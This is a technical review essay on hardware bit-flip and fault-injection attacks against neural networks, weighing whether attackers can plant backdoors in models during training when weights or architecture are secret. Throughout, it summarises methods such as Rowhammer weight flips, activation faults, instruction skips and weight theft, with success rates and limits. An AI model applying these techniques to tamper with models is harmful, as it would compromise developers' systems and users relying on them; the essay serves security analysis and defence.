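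An attacker could have downloaded the exact starting weights for all of these, but would have had to know which ones to download during training, and the companies published their own accounts only after training ended. In some cases the attacker could have made a good guess, since a company that has built one product on a public model may well use the same model for the next version, as Cursor did.

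How well the starting weights predict the later ones depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning leaves almost every exponent unchanged. Consistent with this, the changes to Cursor's trillion-parameter model after each step of reinforcement learning compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". If that means five gigabytes, each step added about one bit of new information for every 26 weights.

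But Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of code before starting reinforcement learning, and pretraining moves weights much further than reinforcement learning does. The resulting model was never public. Thomson Reuters also put its models through an intermediate stage before the final training. Harvey describes Tenet only as post-trained, so Kimi K3's weights may be closer to Tenet's than Kimi K2.5's are to Composer's.

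There is some direct evidence that vulnerable bits in a public language model remain vulnerable in models built from it. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose bits in three public language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then flipped the same bits, one at a time, in nine models that other developers had built from these three by adding the ability to process images.

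The results depended heavily on the search method and the model. One method picked 64 bits in Llama 2, and flipping any one of them cut accuracy by at least half in all three image-reading models built on Llama 2. For Mistral, 62 or 63 of the 64 bits did that much damage. The same method found no bit that did serious damage in Gemma 2 or its descendants. Progressive bit search, the older method, found 3 such bits in Gemma 2 itself, and 5 or 6 of its 64 choices did that much damage in the descendants.

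The models built from Gemma 2 had changed a good deal, with perplexities between 97 and 178 on ordinary text, compared with 13.6 for Gemma 2 itself. Damaging bits can therefore outlast substantial further training. However, Wang and colleagues flipped each bit in software regardless of its current value, so they did not test whether a memory cell that flips in only one direction could have made the change. The damage also didn't depend on a trigger, and many flips made a model give the same answer, often a blank or a new line, to most questions, which any user would notice.

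A backdoor is harder to carry over than damage because it has to respond to a trigger and otherwise leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. The largest model in either of the 2024 attacks has 138 million parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 7,500 times as many. In June 2026, Vuillod and colleagues still listed backdoors in language models as a subject for future research.

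## What if the weights and architecture are secret?

DeepVenom and Weight Bit Poisoning rely on the victim fine-tuning a public model. A company that trains a model from scratch starts from random weights that outsiders have never seen. An attacker who knows the architecture could train a substitute from a different random start, and it might perform as well as the victim's model. But the two networks would store what they have learnt in different places, so bits chosen on the substitute would be almost useless against the victim's model.

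### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network multiplies each neuron's value by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.02. The second has 1.5 and 0.25. For an input of 2,

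output = (2 × 0.5 × 0.02) + (2 × 1.5 × 0.25) = 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.77

Swapping the neurons, along with their weights, only changes the order of the addition, so the output stays the same for every input. But all four weights are now in different places in memory.

| | Original order | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 (into the first neuron) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight 2 (into the second neuron) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
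| Weight 3 (out of the first neuron) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Weight 4 (out of the second neuron) | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Output for an input of 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Output after flipping the second-lowest exponent bit of weight 3 | 0.83 | 3.02 |

The bit in the last row is 0 in both networks, so the flip works in both and quadruples weight 3. In the original order, the flip turns 0.02 into 0.08 and barely affects the output. After the swap, it turns 0.25 into 1, and the output almost quadruples.

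An instruction such as "flip bit 25 of weight 1,042" therefore makes sense only for one ordering of the neurons. In a separately trained network, weight 1,042 probably connects neurons with different roles from those in the original network, so flipping the same bit has an unrelated effect.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, or n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) × ... × 1. Two neurons have 2 orderings, ten have about 3.6 million, and 512 have about 10^1166. Each hidden layer can have its own ordering, so the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50 at 10^55,109, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

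An attack that flips one bit needs the changed weight to connect the right two neurons, but the rest of the ordering doesn't have to match. Between two layers of 512 neurons, the chance is 1 in 512 for each neuron, or about 1 in 260,000 for both. In the last layer, the chance rises to 1 in 512 if the attacker knows the order of the categories, because training cannot rearrange the outputs. Even there, an attack that needs flips at several different neurons has almost no chance of working.

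### Where the order comes from

According to Ainsworth and colleagues, only the random seed determines which of the equivalent neuron orderings a training run reaches. The gradient for a weight depends on the values of the other weights, not on their positions in memory, so swapping two neurons before training on the same data would produce the same network with those two neurons swapped. The optimiser changes what each neuron does but never reorders the neurons, so a fine-tuned model keeps the public model's order.

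*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models began from the same initial weights. The test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the paired neurons are in the same positions. It gives a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the models' initial weights were unrelated.

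| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Starting weights | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Separate random start | 0.60 |
| Amber | Separate random start | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | Below 10^−300 |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | Below 10^−300 |

All five models have the same architecture. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B have unrelated neuron orders, even though both come from Meta. Llemma still has Llama 2's neuron order after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

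Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same public dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. An attacker who copied a victim's architecture, data and training program but used different random starting weights would therefore still get an unrelated neuron order.

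Averaging two models' weights gives similar evidence. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging independently trained networks usually ruins their performance, while fine-tuned versions of one model combine much better. If the positions matched across independently trained networks, the average of two good ones should work reasonably well.

Software can work out which neurons in two networks correspond. The fastest method from Ainsworth and colleagues takes seconds to a few minutes, but it compares the weights of both networks, so an attacker would need the victim's weights to use it. An attacker who already had those weights wouldn't need a substitute network.

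Matching also works less well when the two networks were trained on different data. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) found that pairing neurons by the similarity of their weights worked poorly when each network was trained on a different half of CIFAR-10's categories. Some neurons in one network may have no close counterpart in the other.

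### Does an architecture have built-in weak spots?

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on language models that they say needs no weights, gradients or data from the victim. The attacker needs only the victim's architecture and a public model that shares it.

The search runs ordinary text through the public model and picks the layer that most changes the spread of the signals passing through it. It then scores each weight in that layer:

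score = size of the weight × strength of the signals it multiplies

Finally, it flips the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn and keeps the flip that does the most damage. The score uses the public model's weights, so the attack works without the victim's weights only if the same positions are critical in the victim's model.

Almalky and colleagues did not test the attack on a model whose weights or architecture were secret. They chose bits in six public models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the damage in those same models with the same weights. They used one set of exam questions to choose the bits and other questions and texts to test them. They did not try the bits on a fine-tuned version or on a model trained from a different random start.

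The damage itself was severe. These are the results for models stored in 4-bit integers:

| Model | Bit flips | Perplexity before and after | MMLU score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 13.8 → 665 | 39.5% → 23.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12 | 11.4 → 4,074 | 50.1% → 23.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 16.9 → 236,807 | 41.4% → 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 13.8 → 139 | 56.9% → 22.9% |

In a second experiment, Almalky and colleagues tried to control the errors by targeting multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was C. This time they used test questions to guide the search. Two flips raised the share of these questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong from 25% to 100%. Llama 3 8B got 90% wrong after ten flips, and Mistral got 90% wrong after four. None of these attacks has a trigger, so Invisible Hands sabotages or steers a model but doesn't plant a backdoor.

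Almalky and colleagues conclude that the weak spots come from the architecture, because their search found nearly the same weights with four different datasets. That is good evidence that the choice of data hardly matters, but it doesn't show that a second model with the same architecture has its weak spots in the same places.

Earlier work suggests it would not. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified single weights that a language model can't do without. Setting one such weight to zero in Llama 7B cut its average score on a group of tests from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

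The critical weight is in layer 2 of Llama 7B, at row 3968 and column 7003. In Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture but a separate random start, it is in layer 1, at row 2533 and column 7890. Meta fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B from the base model, and the critical weight is in the same place in both. We would expect this pattern if the position comes from the starting weights.

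Knowing the architecture narrows the search. Yu and colleagues always found these weights in the same type of matrix, usually in an early layer. But each of those matrices in Llama 7B has about 45 million entries, and the attacker would still have to find the right one.

The size of a weight is not a reliable guide to its importance either. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the critical weights listed by Yu and colleagues to zero in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, and this had no measurable effect.

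Invisible Hands would therefore probably work on a fine-tuned version of the public model, since bit flips that damage the public model often damage fine-tuned versions too. Against a model trained from its own random initialization, it would probably do little better than random flips in the same type of layer.

### A public encoder and a private decoder

Groan, a 2024 attack from *Tossing in the Dark* by Wang, Tang and colleagues, does plant a triggered backdoor, but only part of the victim's model is secret. The model has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a label. Many organisations download a public encoder, leave its weights unchanged and train only their own decoder.

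The attacker knows every weight in the encoder and can flip its bits. The attacker does not know the decoder's weights, layers or training data, and cannot flip its bits. This rules out methods such as the Targeted Bit Trojan and OneFlip, which change the last layer. The attacker can calculate how a flip changes the features, but not how that change will affect the decoder's output.

Groan fills this gap by querying the victim model. The attacker submits pictures, records the labels and trains a substitute decoder on them, using 3,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. The first third of the queries use ordinary pictures. The rest use pictures that are hard for the substitute to classify, half of them with a trial trigger, because these reveal the most about where the real decoder switches from one label to another.

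The attacker attaches the substitute decoder to the real encoder, then alternates between improving the trigger and choosing which bits to flip. The trigger search also increases the values of the features most closely linked to the target label, which makes the trigger less dependent on the particular substitute. The bit search, like DeepHammer's, considers only bits that match a vulnerable memory cell.

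| Model | Task | Parameters | Bit flips | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 11 | 87.7% → 86.7% | 89.3% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 132 million | 20 | 88.1% → 83.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 138 million | 14 | 88.4% → 84.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23 million | 27 | 76.0% → 72.5% | 84.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 86 million | 85 | 78.9% → 76.6% | 89.4% |
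| ViT-H | ImageNet | 632 million | 136 | 79.9% → 76.0% | 91.6% |

The attack had an average success rate of 89.9% but lowered clean accuracy by about three points, much more than DeepVenom's 0.1%. An attentive owner might notice the loss, especially on VGG-11.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the three CIFAR-10 models. With only random queries, the success rate fell to between 54% and 67%, and VGG-11's clean accuracy dropped to 61%. With the trigger method from the Targeted Bit Trojan, the backdoor worked 85% to 94% of the time on the substitute but only 41% to 50% on the victim. Cai and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved the whole Targeted Bit Trojan to another model.

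The attack's success seems to come mostly from the flips. In another test, a change to the search left only one or two flips, and the success rate was 2.2% or less.

Groan shows that an attacker can work around a secret decoder, but it relies on an encoder that is public and never changes. A company training a whole model from scratch has no such encoder, and outsiders normally can't query an unfinished model. If a company starts from a public encoder and fine-tunes it along with the decoder, the encoder's weights drift from the public copy, as they do in the models that DeepVenom attacks.

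### Stealing the weights first

An attacker could also try to read the secret weights before choosing which bits to flip. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) did this to an image classifier deployed on an ordinary processor. Whether Rowhammer flips a vulnerable cell depends partly on the data stored nearby, so faults in the attacker's own memory can reveal some of the victim's bits. The attacker still had to know the architecture.

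The main target was a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, each stored in 8 bits. After about 4,000 rounds, Rakin and colleagues had read the top bit of more than 90% of the weights and every bit of 55% to 63% of them. Reading all the bits they could took 17.3 days. Concentrating on the top bits took 10.4 days, but in this format the top bit gives only the sign and leaves 128 possible values for the weight.

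They then trained a copy of the network, using the leaked bits to restrict its weights and about 8% of the victim's training data to fill in the rest.

| What the attacker knew | Copy's accuracy | Share of pictures on which the copy and the victim agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Architecture and leaked top bits | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Architecture and all leaked bits | 89.2% | 90.6% |

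The victim's own accuracy was 93.2%. The extra week of reading hardly improved the copy, so an attacker can imitate a network's behaviour without knowing most of its bits. But a bit search needs the exact values. Rakin and colleagues used their copies to design altered pictures that fooled the victim, not to choose bit flips.

The method is also slow, recovering about four complete weights per second. At that rate, recovering the same share of a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 30 years. Only 0.017% of the memory cells in the test machine were vulnerable. Memory with more vulnerable cells would leak faster, but it would have to leak much faster to make the method practical for a model that size.

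Training makes this harder because the weights keep changing. The deployed model's weights were fixed, so bits read on the first day and the seventeenth belonged to the same set of weights. In a training run, each reading would come from a different step, so the attacker would have a mixture of weights that never existed together. If a run takes one step every five seconds, 17.3 days covers about 300,000 steps. By extrapolation from the movement in Olmo 3's late pretraining, about a third of the exponents read on the first day would be wrong by the end.

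Encrypting the weights in memory would also block this kind of theft, because the attacker would recover only scrambled bits. Rakin and colleagues mention Intel's protected memory regions as one way to do this, but warn that programs run several times slower inside them.

### What developers disclose

Invisible Hands, Groan and DeepSteal depend on knowing at least part of the architecture. Without it, an attacker can't build a matching substitute or tell which weight a piece of memory holds. But the architecture may be easier to uncover than the weights. Rakin and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that revealed a network's layers through the traces it left in shared hardware.

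Developers differ widely in what they publish:

| What the developer publishes | Example | What the attacker no longer has to find out | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor architecture | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Nothing | Architecture, neuron order and weights |
| The name of the public starting model | Composer 2 (2026) | Architecture, neuron order and starting weights | Changes made by further training |
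| Final weights | Qwen3 (2025), Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Everything about the finished model's weights | Neuron order and weights of any new model trained from scratch |
| Checkpoints from the training run | Olmo 3 (2025) | Architecture, neuron order and the weights at each checkpoint | Changes since the latest checkpoint |

Almalky and colleagues argue that the architecture is usually public, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as an example of what companies disclose. But the card mainly reports tests of the models' abilities and safety. It doesn't give the number or sizes of the layers or the number of parameters, so it wouldn't help an attacker build a substitute model.

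Secrecy can also fail after training. Miqu-70B, a confidential Mistral model, leaked. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the order of its neurons that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B. Anyone with the leaked file had the exact weights needed to attack a deployed copy.

An open-weight release gives everyone the same access to the finished weights. Attackers can then use the methods for finished models against anyone who runs the model, and the methods for public starting models against anyone who fine-tunes it. The release comes too late to help them attack the training run that produced the model.

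A published model may help an attacker with the next training run if the developer continues from its weights. If the developer starts again from random weights, the attacker can learn at most the architecture from the old model. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with the later Llama 3.1 70B and found no sign of a shared neuron order (p = 0.57).

The most useful disclosure for an attack on training is a checkpoint that becomes available during the run. Even an early checkpoint reveals the order of the neurons, and a recent one also matches most of the current weights' exponents. The timing of a disclosure therefore matters more than its level of detail. The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate checkpoints with the finished models, after training had ended.

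## Can an attacker flip something other than weights?

An attacker who flips weight bits has to know the weights at least roughly, but training keeps changing them, so several research groups have looked for other targets. Some attacks disturb the values that a network computes while it trains, so that training writes the backdoor into the weights. Others flip bits in program code, which stays the same during training.

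### Faults that training learns from

An activation is the output of one neuron for one example. In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) proposed flipping bits in activations during training. They said they chose activations because the weights keep changing. Members of the same group published DeepVenom two years later.

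The attacker picks a target category, such as "bird", and flips bits in the activations only while the network is processing a training picture of a bird. The picture and its label are genuine, but the flips make some activations much larger than usual. After enough pictures like this, the network learns to associate the unusual activations with birds. After training, the network classifies any input that produces similar activations as "bird", and the attacker needs no more bit flips.

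This works because a weight's gradient depends on the activation it multiplies. In the last layer, the gradient is the error in the category's score times that activation. If the network gives a picture of a bird a 90% probability of being one, the error is −0.1, and with an activation of 0.02 the gradient is −0.002. If a flip raises the activation to 0.32 and the probability stays the same, the gradient is −0.032. Plain gradient descent then strengthens the connection between that neuron and "bird" 16 times as much as it would have without the flip. The published attack works on the same principle, but it disturbs an earlier layer, so the effect passes through more weights.

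The altered activation disappears when the program moves on to the next batch, but the optimiser writes the resulting weight update into the master weights as usual. Each further fault reinforces that update. Random faults don't plant a backdoor this way because they fall on examples of every category.

The attacker needs to know very little about the network to choose a bit. In the networks that Cai and colleagues examined, most activations lay between −1 and 1. Flipping a sign or mantissa bit changes the value too little to affect training, and flipping the top exponent bit does so much damage that training can't recover. They chose the sixth exponent bit from the top, which is the third-lowest. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the activation by 16.

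The attacker must know part of the model's architecture to choose a layer. Each activation in an image classifier depends on one region of the picture, and these regions grow from layer to layer. The attacker wants a layer late enough that the region can hold a useful trigger, but early enough that the region fits inside the small patch the trigger occupies.

### Finding the trigger afterwards

The attacker has changed activations rather than pixels, so they don't yet know which pixels will activate the backdoor. To find out, they query the deployed model, searching a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, about 1% of the picture. For each pixel, the attacker submits one version of the picture with that pixel black and one with it white, then keeps whichever gives the target category higher confidence. Three passes over the patch take about 2,900 queries. The search works only if the service returns confidence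 scores and doesn't block someone who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

Cai and colleagues tested five classifiers, all pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for ten passes through the new training data.

| Model | Task | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | −0.2 |
| SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | −2.8 |
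| VGG13 | House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | +0.1 |

On average, the attack had a 99.98% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 0.60%. Most of that loss came from SqueezeNet, which has only half a million parameters. Cai and colleagues suggest that such a small network is less able to tolerate the disturbance.

On VGG16, the backdoor still formed when only 10% of batches contained a fault. The same trigger search on a model trained without faults produced a pattern that succeeded less than 25% of the time, so the faults account for most of the effect. The evidence is less clear for DeepVenom's ResNets, where the trigger alone achieved about half the success rate.

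### The price of not knowing the weights

The attack replaces a few well-chosen flips with many simple ones. In each batch of 64 pictures, the attacker picks one picture and makes one flip in each of the layer's channels (the separate grids of activations it produces). VGG16 has 64 channels at that point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so ten passes make about 7,800 batches and the attack needs about 500,000 flips. With faults in only 10% of batches, it still needs about 50,000, while DeepVenom needed between 11 and 49.

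An attacker who targets activations must also time each flip. A weight stays in memory for the whole run, but flipping a bit in an activation affects the network's output only if it happens between one layer writing the value and the next reading it. That interval is usually a small fraction of a second. Rowhammer takes time to flip a bit, so it is poorly suited to data that is soon discarded.

The hardest requirement may be knowing which activations belong to a picture with a particular label, such as bird. A random batch of 64 CIFAR-10 pictures contains about six birds, and training programs normally shuffle the pictures before each pass. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify the right activations without prior knowledge of the training data, but they don't explain how. In a large run, the attacker would also have to find out which device was processing the right example.

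The experiments simulated Rowhammer instead of using it on a live training run. Cai and colleagues measured real memory modules and found that the more resistant ones might not have enough vulnerable cells at the same position within a memory page. They then simulated flips spread over as many as 64 positions, and the success rate hardly changed. This makes a shortage of vulnerable cells less of a problem but doesn't address the timing or the labels.

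### Skipping instructions

A fault can also change an activation by making the processor skip an instruction. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) applied this to ReLU, which passes on a neuron's value if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Skipping one instruction forces the output to zero whatever the input.

The attacker does this for some training examples of the target category. When every neuron in a layer outputs zero, the next layer's output depends only on its biases, the constants its neurons add to their inputs. Training adjusts the biases and the later layers until the network assigns an all-zero layer to the target category. If the attacker faults only some of the neurons, the network learns to associate zeros from those neurons with the category.

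To use the backdoor, the attacker computes a "fooling input" that makes the same neurons output zero without any fault. In the first hidden layer, this means finding pixel values for which

(pixels × weights) + bias ≤ 0

for every neuron that the attacker faulted. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.1. Inputs of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. A real attack has to satisfy many such conditions with one picture, and sometimes no picture satisfies them all.

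FooBaR assumes the attacker has physical access to the training computer, can see each example, and can disturb the chip while it processes the chosen ones. Afterwards, the attacker must recover the weights leading into the faulted neurons, but not the rest of the network. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that physical access to training servers is usually limited, so a real attack would probably need to cause the faults remotely.

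The experiments simulated the faults in software and tested only small networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The main network had 128 neurons in its first hidden layer. The attacker injected faults during training on half the pictures of the target digit, then built 12 fooling inputs for each trained network, most of them resembling computer icons. With at least 25 neurons faulted, the networks classified between 60% and 100% of these inputs as the target digit. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without an attack.

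In a small convolutional network, the type that most image classifiers use, faulting 20% of the neurons in one layer gave a success rate of 66%, and faulting 40% gave 100%. At 60% and above, the conditions contradicted one another, so no fooling input existed.

Breier and colleagues note that retraining the network without faults removes the attacker's advantage. The weights change, so the old fooling inputs no longer produce zeros. So although FooBaR can plant a backdoor without knowing the weights in advance, the attacker has to learn some of them once they have stopped changing.

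### A larger version, and a comparison with DeepVenom

Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, extended the idea to full-sized image classifiers. They replaced the system of conditions with an optimisation that gradually alters a picture to reduce

loss = distance of the faulted layer's outputs from zero + visible change to the picture

The search takes up to 200 steps, and the change is often too faint to see. Following the gradient of this loss requires the finished model's weights, and Martínez-Mejía and colleagues assume the attacker has both these weights and the model's code.

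They took public models pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on the same data. For 90% of the training pictures in the target category, they set every ReLU output in one layer to zero. On VGG-19, after one pass through the data, the success rate was 6.9% for an early layer, 46.0% for a middle one and 98.3% for a late one. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 needed ten passes to reach 97.9% and 88.9%. One passage in the paper gives 82.25% for ResNet-50, which contradicts the paper's introduction and results table.

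The DenseNet-121 result is weaker than it looks because the model gave the target category a confidence of 10% or less in every successful case. That can be enough to rank first among 1,000 categories, but Martínez-Mejía and colleagues say that an answer with very low confidence would make a victim suspicious.

DeepBaR's authors compare it favourably with DeepVenom, but the two attacks have different requirements.

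| | DeepVenom | DeepBaR |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker faults | Weight bits | Instructions that compute activations |
| Number of faults | 11 to 49 | Every ReLU in a layer, for 90% of the target category's pictures |
| How the researchers caused the faults | Real Rowhammer on CPUs | Simulation in software |
| Training data | 5% of the victim's | None, but the attacker must recognise the target category during training |
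| Finished model's weights | Not needed | Needed |
| Trigger | One visible patch that works on any picture | Faint noise computed separately for each picture |
| Success rates in DeepBaR's comparison | 97.4% on a VGG, 97.0% on a ResNet | 98.3% on VGG-19, 97.9% on ResNet-50 |

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because DeepVenom's figures come from the smaller VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The tasks also differed, since ImageNet has far more categories than the datasets in DeepVenom's tests, which makes it harder to force a chosen wrong label. With experiments this different, a gap of about one point is weak evidence that either attack is stronger.

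The number of faults DeepBaR needs is a serious obstacle. ImageNet has about 1,280 training pictures per category, so the attacker must fault roughly 1,150 of them in each pass. In VGG-19's last group of convolutional layers, each layer has about 100,000 ReLU outputs per picture. If each output required one skipped instruction, a single pass would need more than 100 million skips. A processor that handles several outputs with one instruction would need fewer, but the attacker would still have to avoid faulting the other pictures in the batch. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work to say that instruction skips are relatively easy to cause, but they did not cause any themselves.

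It is also unclear how much the backdoor adds for an attacker who has the finished weights, because such an attacker can often alter a picture to fool an untampered network. In DeepBaR's comparison, a method that does this succeeded more than 99% of the time without any faults, although it needed the full training set and left more visible noise. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues define a check for whether the clean model still classifies the altered pictures correctly, but they don't report its results.

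In one tested defence, the owner trains the backdoored VGG-19 further on 1,000 of the attacker's altered pictures mixed with about 35,000 ordinary ones, which cuts the attack's success rate to 5.3%. To use this defence in practice, the owner would need to know or guess which layer and category the attacker had chosen.

A more recent attack uses a hardware fault as the trigger. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise the activation pattern that a particular fault produces. The attacker later causes that fault in a device running the model, such as a small processor in a camera. The input contains no trigger, but the attacker has to reach the device every time, so the method loses the main benefit of planting a backdoor during training.

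### Flipping bits in program code

Program code is a much steadier target than weights or activations. The instructions for multiplying two matrices stay the same throughout training, and anyone can study them if the software is public.

*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this in an attack called FrameFlip. Popular machine-learning programs running on ordinary processors use a shared library, such as OpenBLAS, for their matrix arithmetic. The library's code contains many branches, where the processor tests a condition and either jumps to another instruction or carries on. For many branches, flipping one bit reverses the test, so that "jump if equal" becomes "jump if not equal". The program keeps running but does the wrong arithmetic.

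The attacker finds a suitable branch in advance by reversing each one in a private copy of the library and measuring how well a model then performs. Li and colleagues compared 116 branches on ten combinations of network and dataset. The most damaging branches were largely the same across all ten, so an attacker could choose one without knowing the victim's weights or even its architecture. Li and colleagues then used Rowhammer to flip the bit on a real machine. Three ImageNet classifiers, previously 72% to 76% accurate, misclassified every image.

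FrameFlip is presented as a way to attack models whose weights change. Some deployed models keep learning from new data, which can make a list of weight bits useless, but the library that FrameFlip targets does not change. One defence runs a second, simpler model and compares the answers. It failed because both models used the same damaged library, so it raised false alarms about almost everything.

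*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs. Developers compile a finished model to make it run efficiently on particular hardware. The compiled program contains instructions specific to the model's structure, and the weights are stored in a separate part of the program or in another file.

Two models with the same structure but different weights can compile to identical instructions, so the same bit flip can damage both. To find such flips, the attacker builds several models with the victim's structure, trains each on random noise with random labels, and compiles them with the same compiler as the victim. The attacker then looks for bits that ruin all of these models when flipped. With ten models, about 70% of the bits found this way also ruined the victim when flipped, compared with about 2% of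 randomly chosen bits.

This is much better evidence that an architecture has built-in weak spots than *Invisible Hands* offered for weight bits, because training doesn't rearrange the instructions the compiler generates.

Chen and colleagues attacked nine compiled classifiers five times each, using Rowhammer on real memory. The attacks needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, and 71.1% of them succeeded on the first flip. Models with 8-bit weights, which usually resist weight flips better, were almost as easy to ruin as the others.

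| | FrameFlip | Attack on compiled models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bit is | A maths library that many models share | The victim model's own program |
| What the attacker must know | Which library the victim uses | The model's structure and compiler |
| What the attacker need not know | Weights and architecture | Weights and training data |
| Flips needed | 1 | 1.4 on average |
| Triggered backdoor | No | No |
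| Tested on a model in training | No | No |

Neither attack produces a backdoor, because the damage affects ordinary inputs. The closest result is a group of flips that bias a compiled model towards one answer. In one classifier of clothing pictures, 8,543 of the 9,585 damaging bits made the same category the most common answer, while no bit did this for another category. An attacker with the right flip could influence the model's output, but the effect would occur with or without a trigger in the input, and the model's owner would soon notice.

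A backdoor would be much harder to create by flipping an instruction. The flipped instruction applies the same rule to every example and contains no information about a trigger, so the attacker would need another way to make the network treat triggered inputs differently. Weights can store that information because the attacker can optimise them for a particular trigger.

Both studies concern models already in use. FrameFlip's threat model assumes that nobody tampers with training, and the compilers that Chen and colleagues tested take a trained model as input. Training also uses matrix multiplication, so a flip in the library would probably disrupt a training run on an ordinary processor, but the likely result is a nonsensical loss. Large runs use graphics processors, which have their own maths libraries, and Li and colleagues have not explored whether their attack could work there.

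An attacker might reach a model in training indirectly, by corrupting another network that generates its training data. Chen and colleagues flipped a bit in a network that generates pictures of handwritten digits, and it began to produce only 1s and 9s. A model trained on these pictures might learn a bias towards those digits. Chen and colleagues did not train a second model to test this, and the result would be a general bias, with no trigger.

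### When the attacker trains the model

Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) approached the problem of unknown weights differently in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*. Their attacker trains the model, releases it for others to use, and later flips a bit in a victim's copy. The attacker could be someone who publishes models online or an employee who trains models at the victim's company.

The attacker trains two versions of the model together. The released version behaves normally, while the other misclassifies one picture the attacker has chosen, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign. The training procedure is designed to keep both versions accurate on ordinary pictures and make them differ in as few bits as possible.

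In tests on VGG-16 with 8-bit weights, the released version differed from an ordinary trained model by about 11 bits, but only 1.04 further flips on average turned it into the malicious version. The attacker therefore makes most of the changes before release, when no hardware faults are needed. Across all the models tested, the flips needed after release averaged between 1.02 and 1.18, and the method found a suitable pair of versions for at least 99.5% of the chosen pictures.

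The attack lowers the model's accuracy. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% in the original model to 92.4% in the released version and 89.0% after the flip. On ImageNet, the total loss was less than one percentage point. Targeting several pictures at once was harder. With four pictures, the attacker needed about six flips, which left accuracy at 75.6%.

This attack is not quite a backdoor, because no trigger makes the model misclassify other pictures, but it shares a backdoor's main advantage, which is that it is hard to detect. Dong and colleagues ran a backdoor scanner on 100 released models for each of several networks, and it flagged none of them. The released model classifies even the chosen picture correctly, so there is no malicious behaviour to find until the attacker flips the bit.

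Weight changes during training don't disrupt this attack because the attacker controls the training and makes the flip after it ends. By then, the attacker has an exact copy of the finished model. An outsider tampering with someone else's run has neither a finished model nor an exact copy. Anyone who controls the training could also plant an ordinary backdoor without a hardware fault, so the later flip mainly helps the attacker get the model past an inspection.

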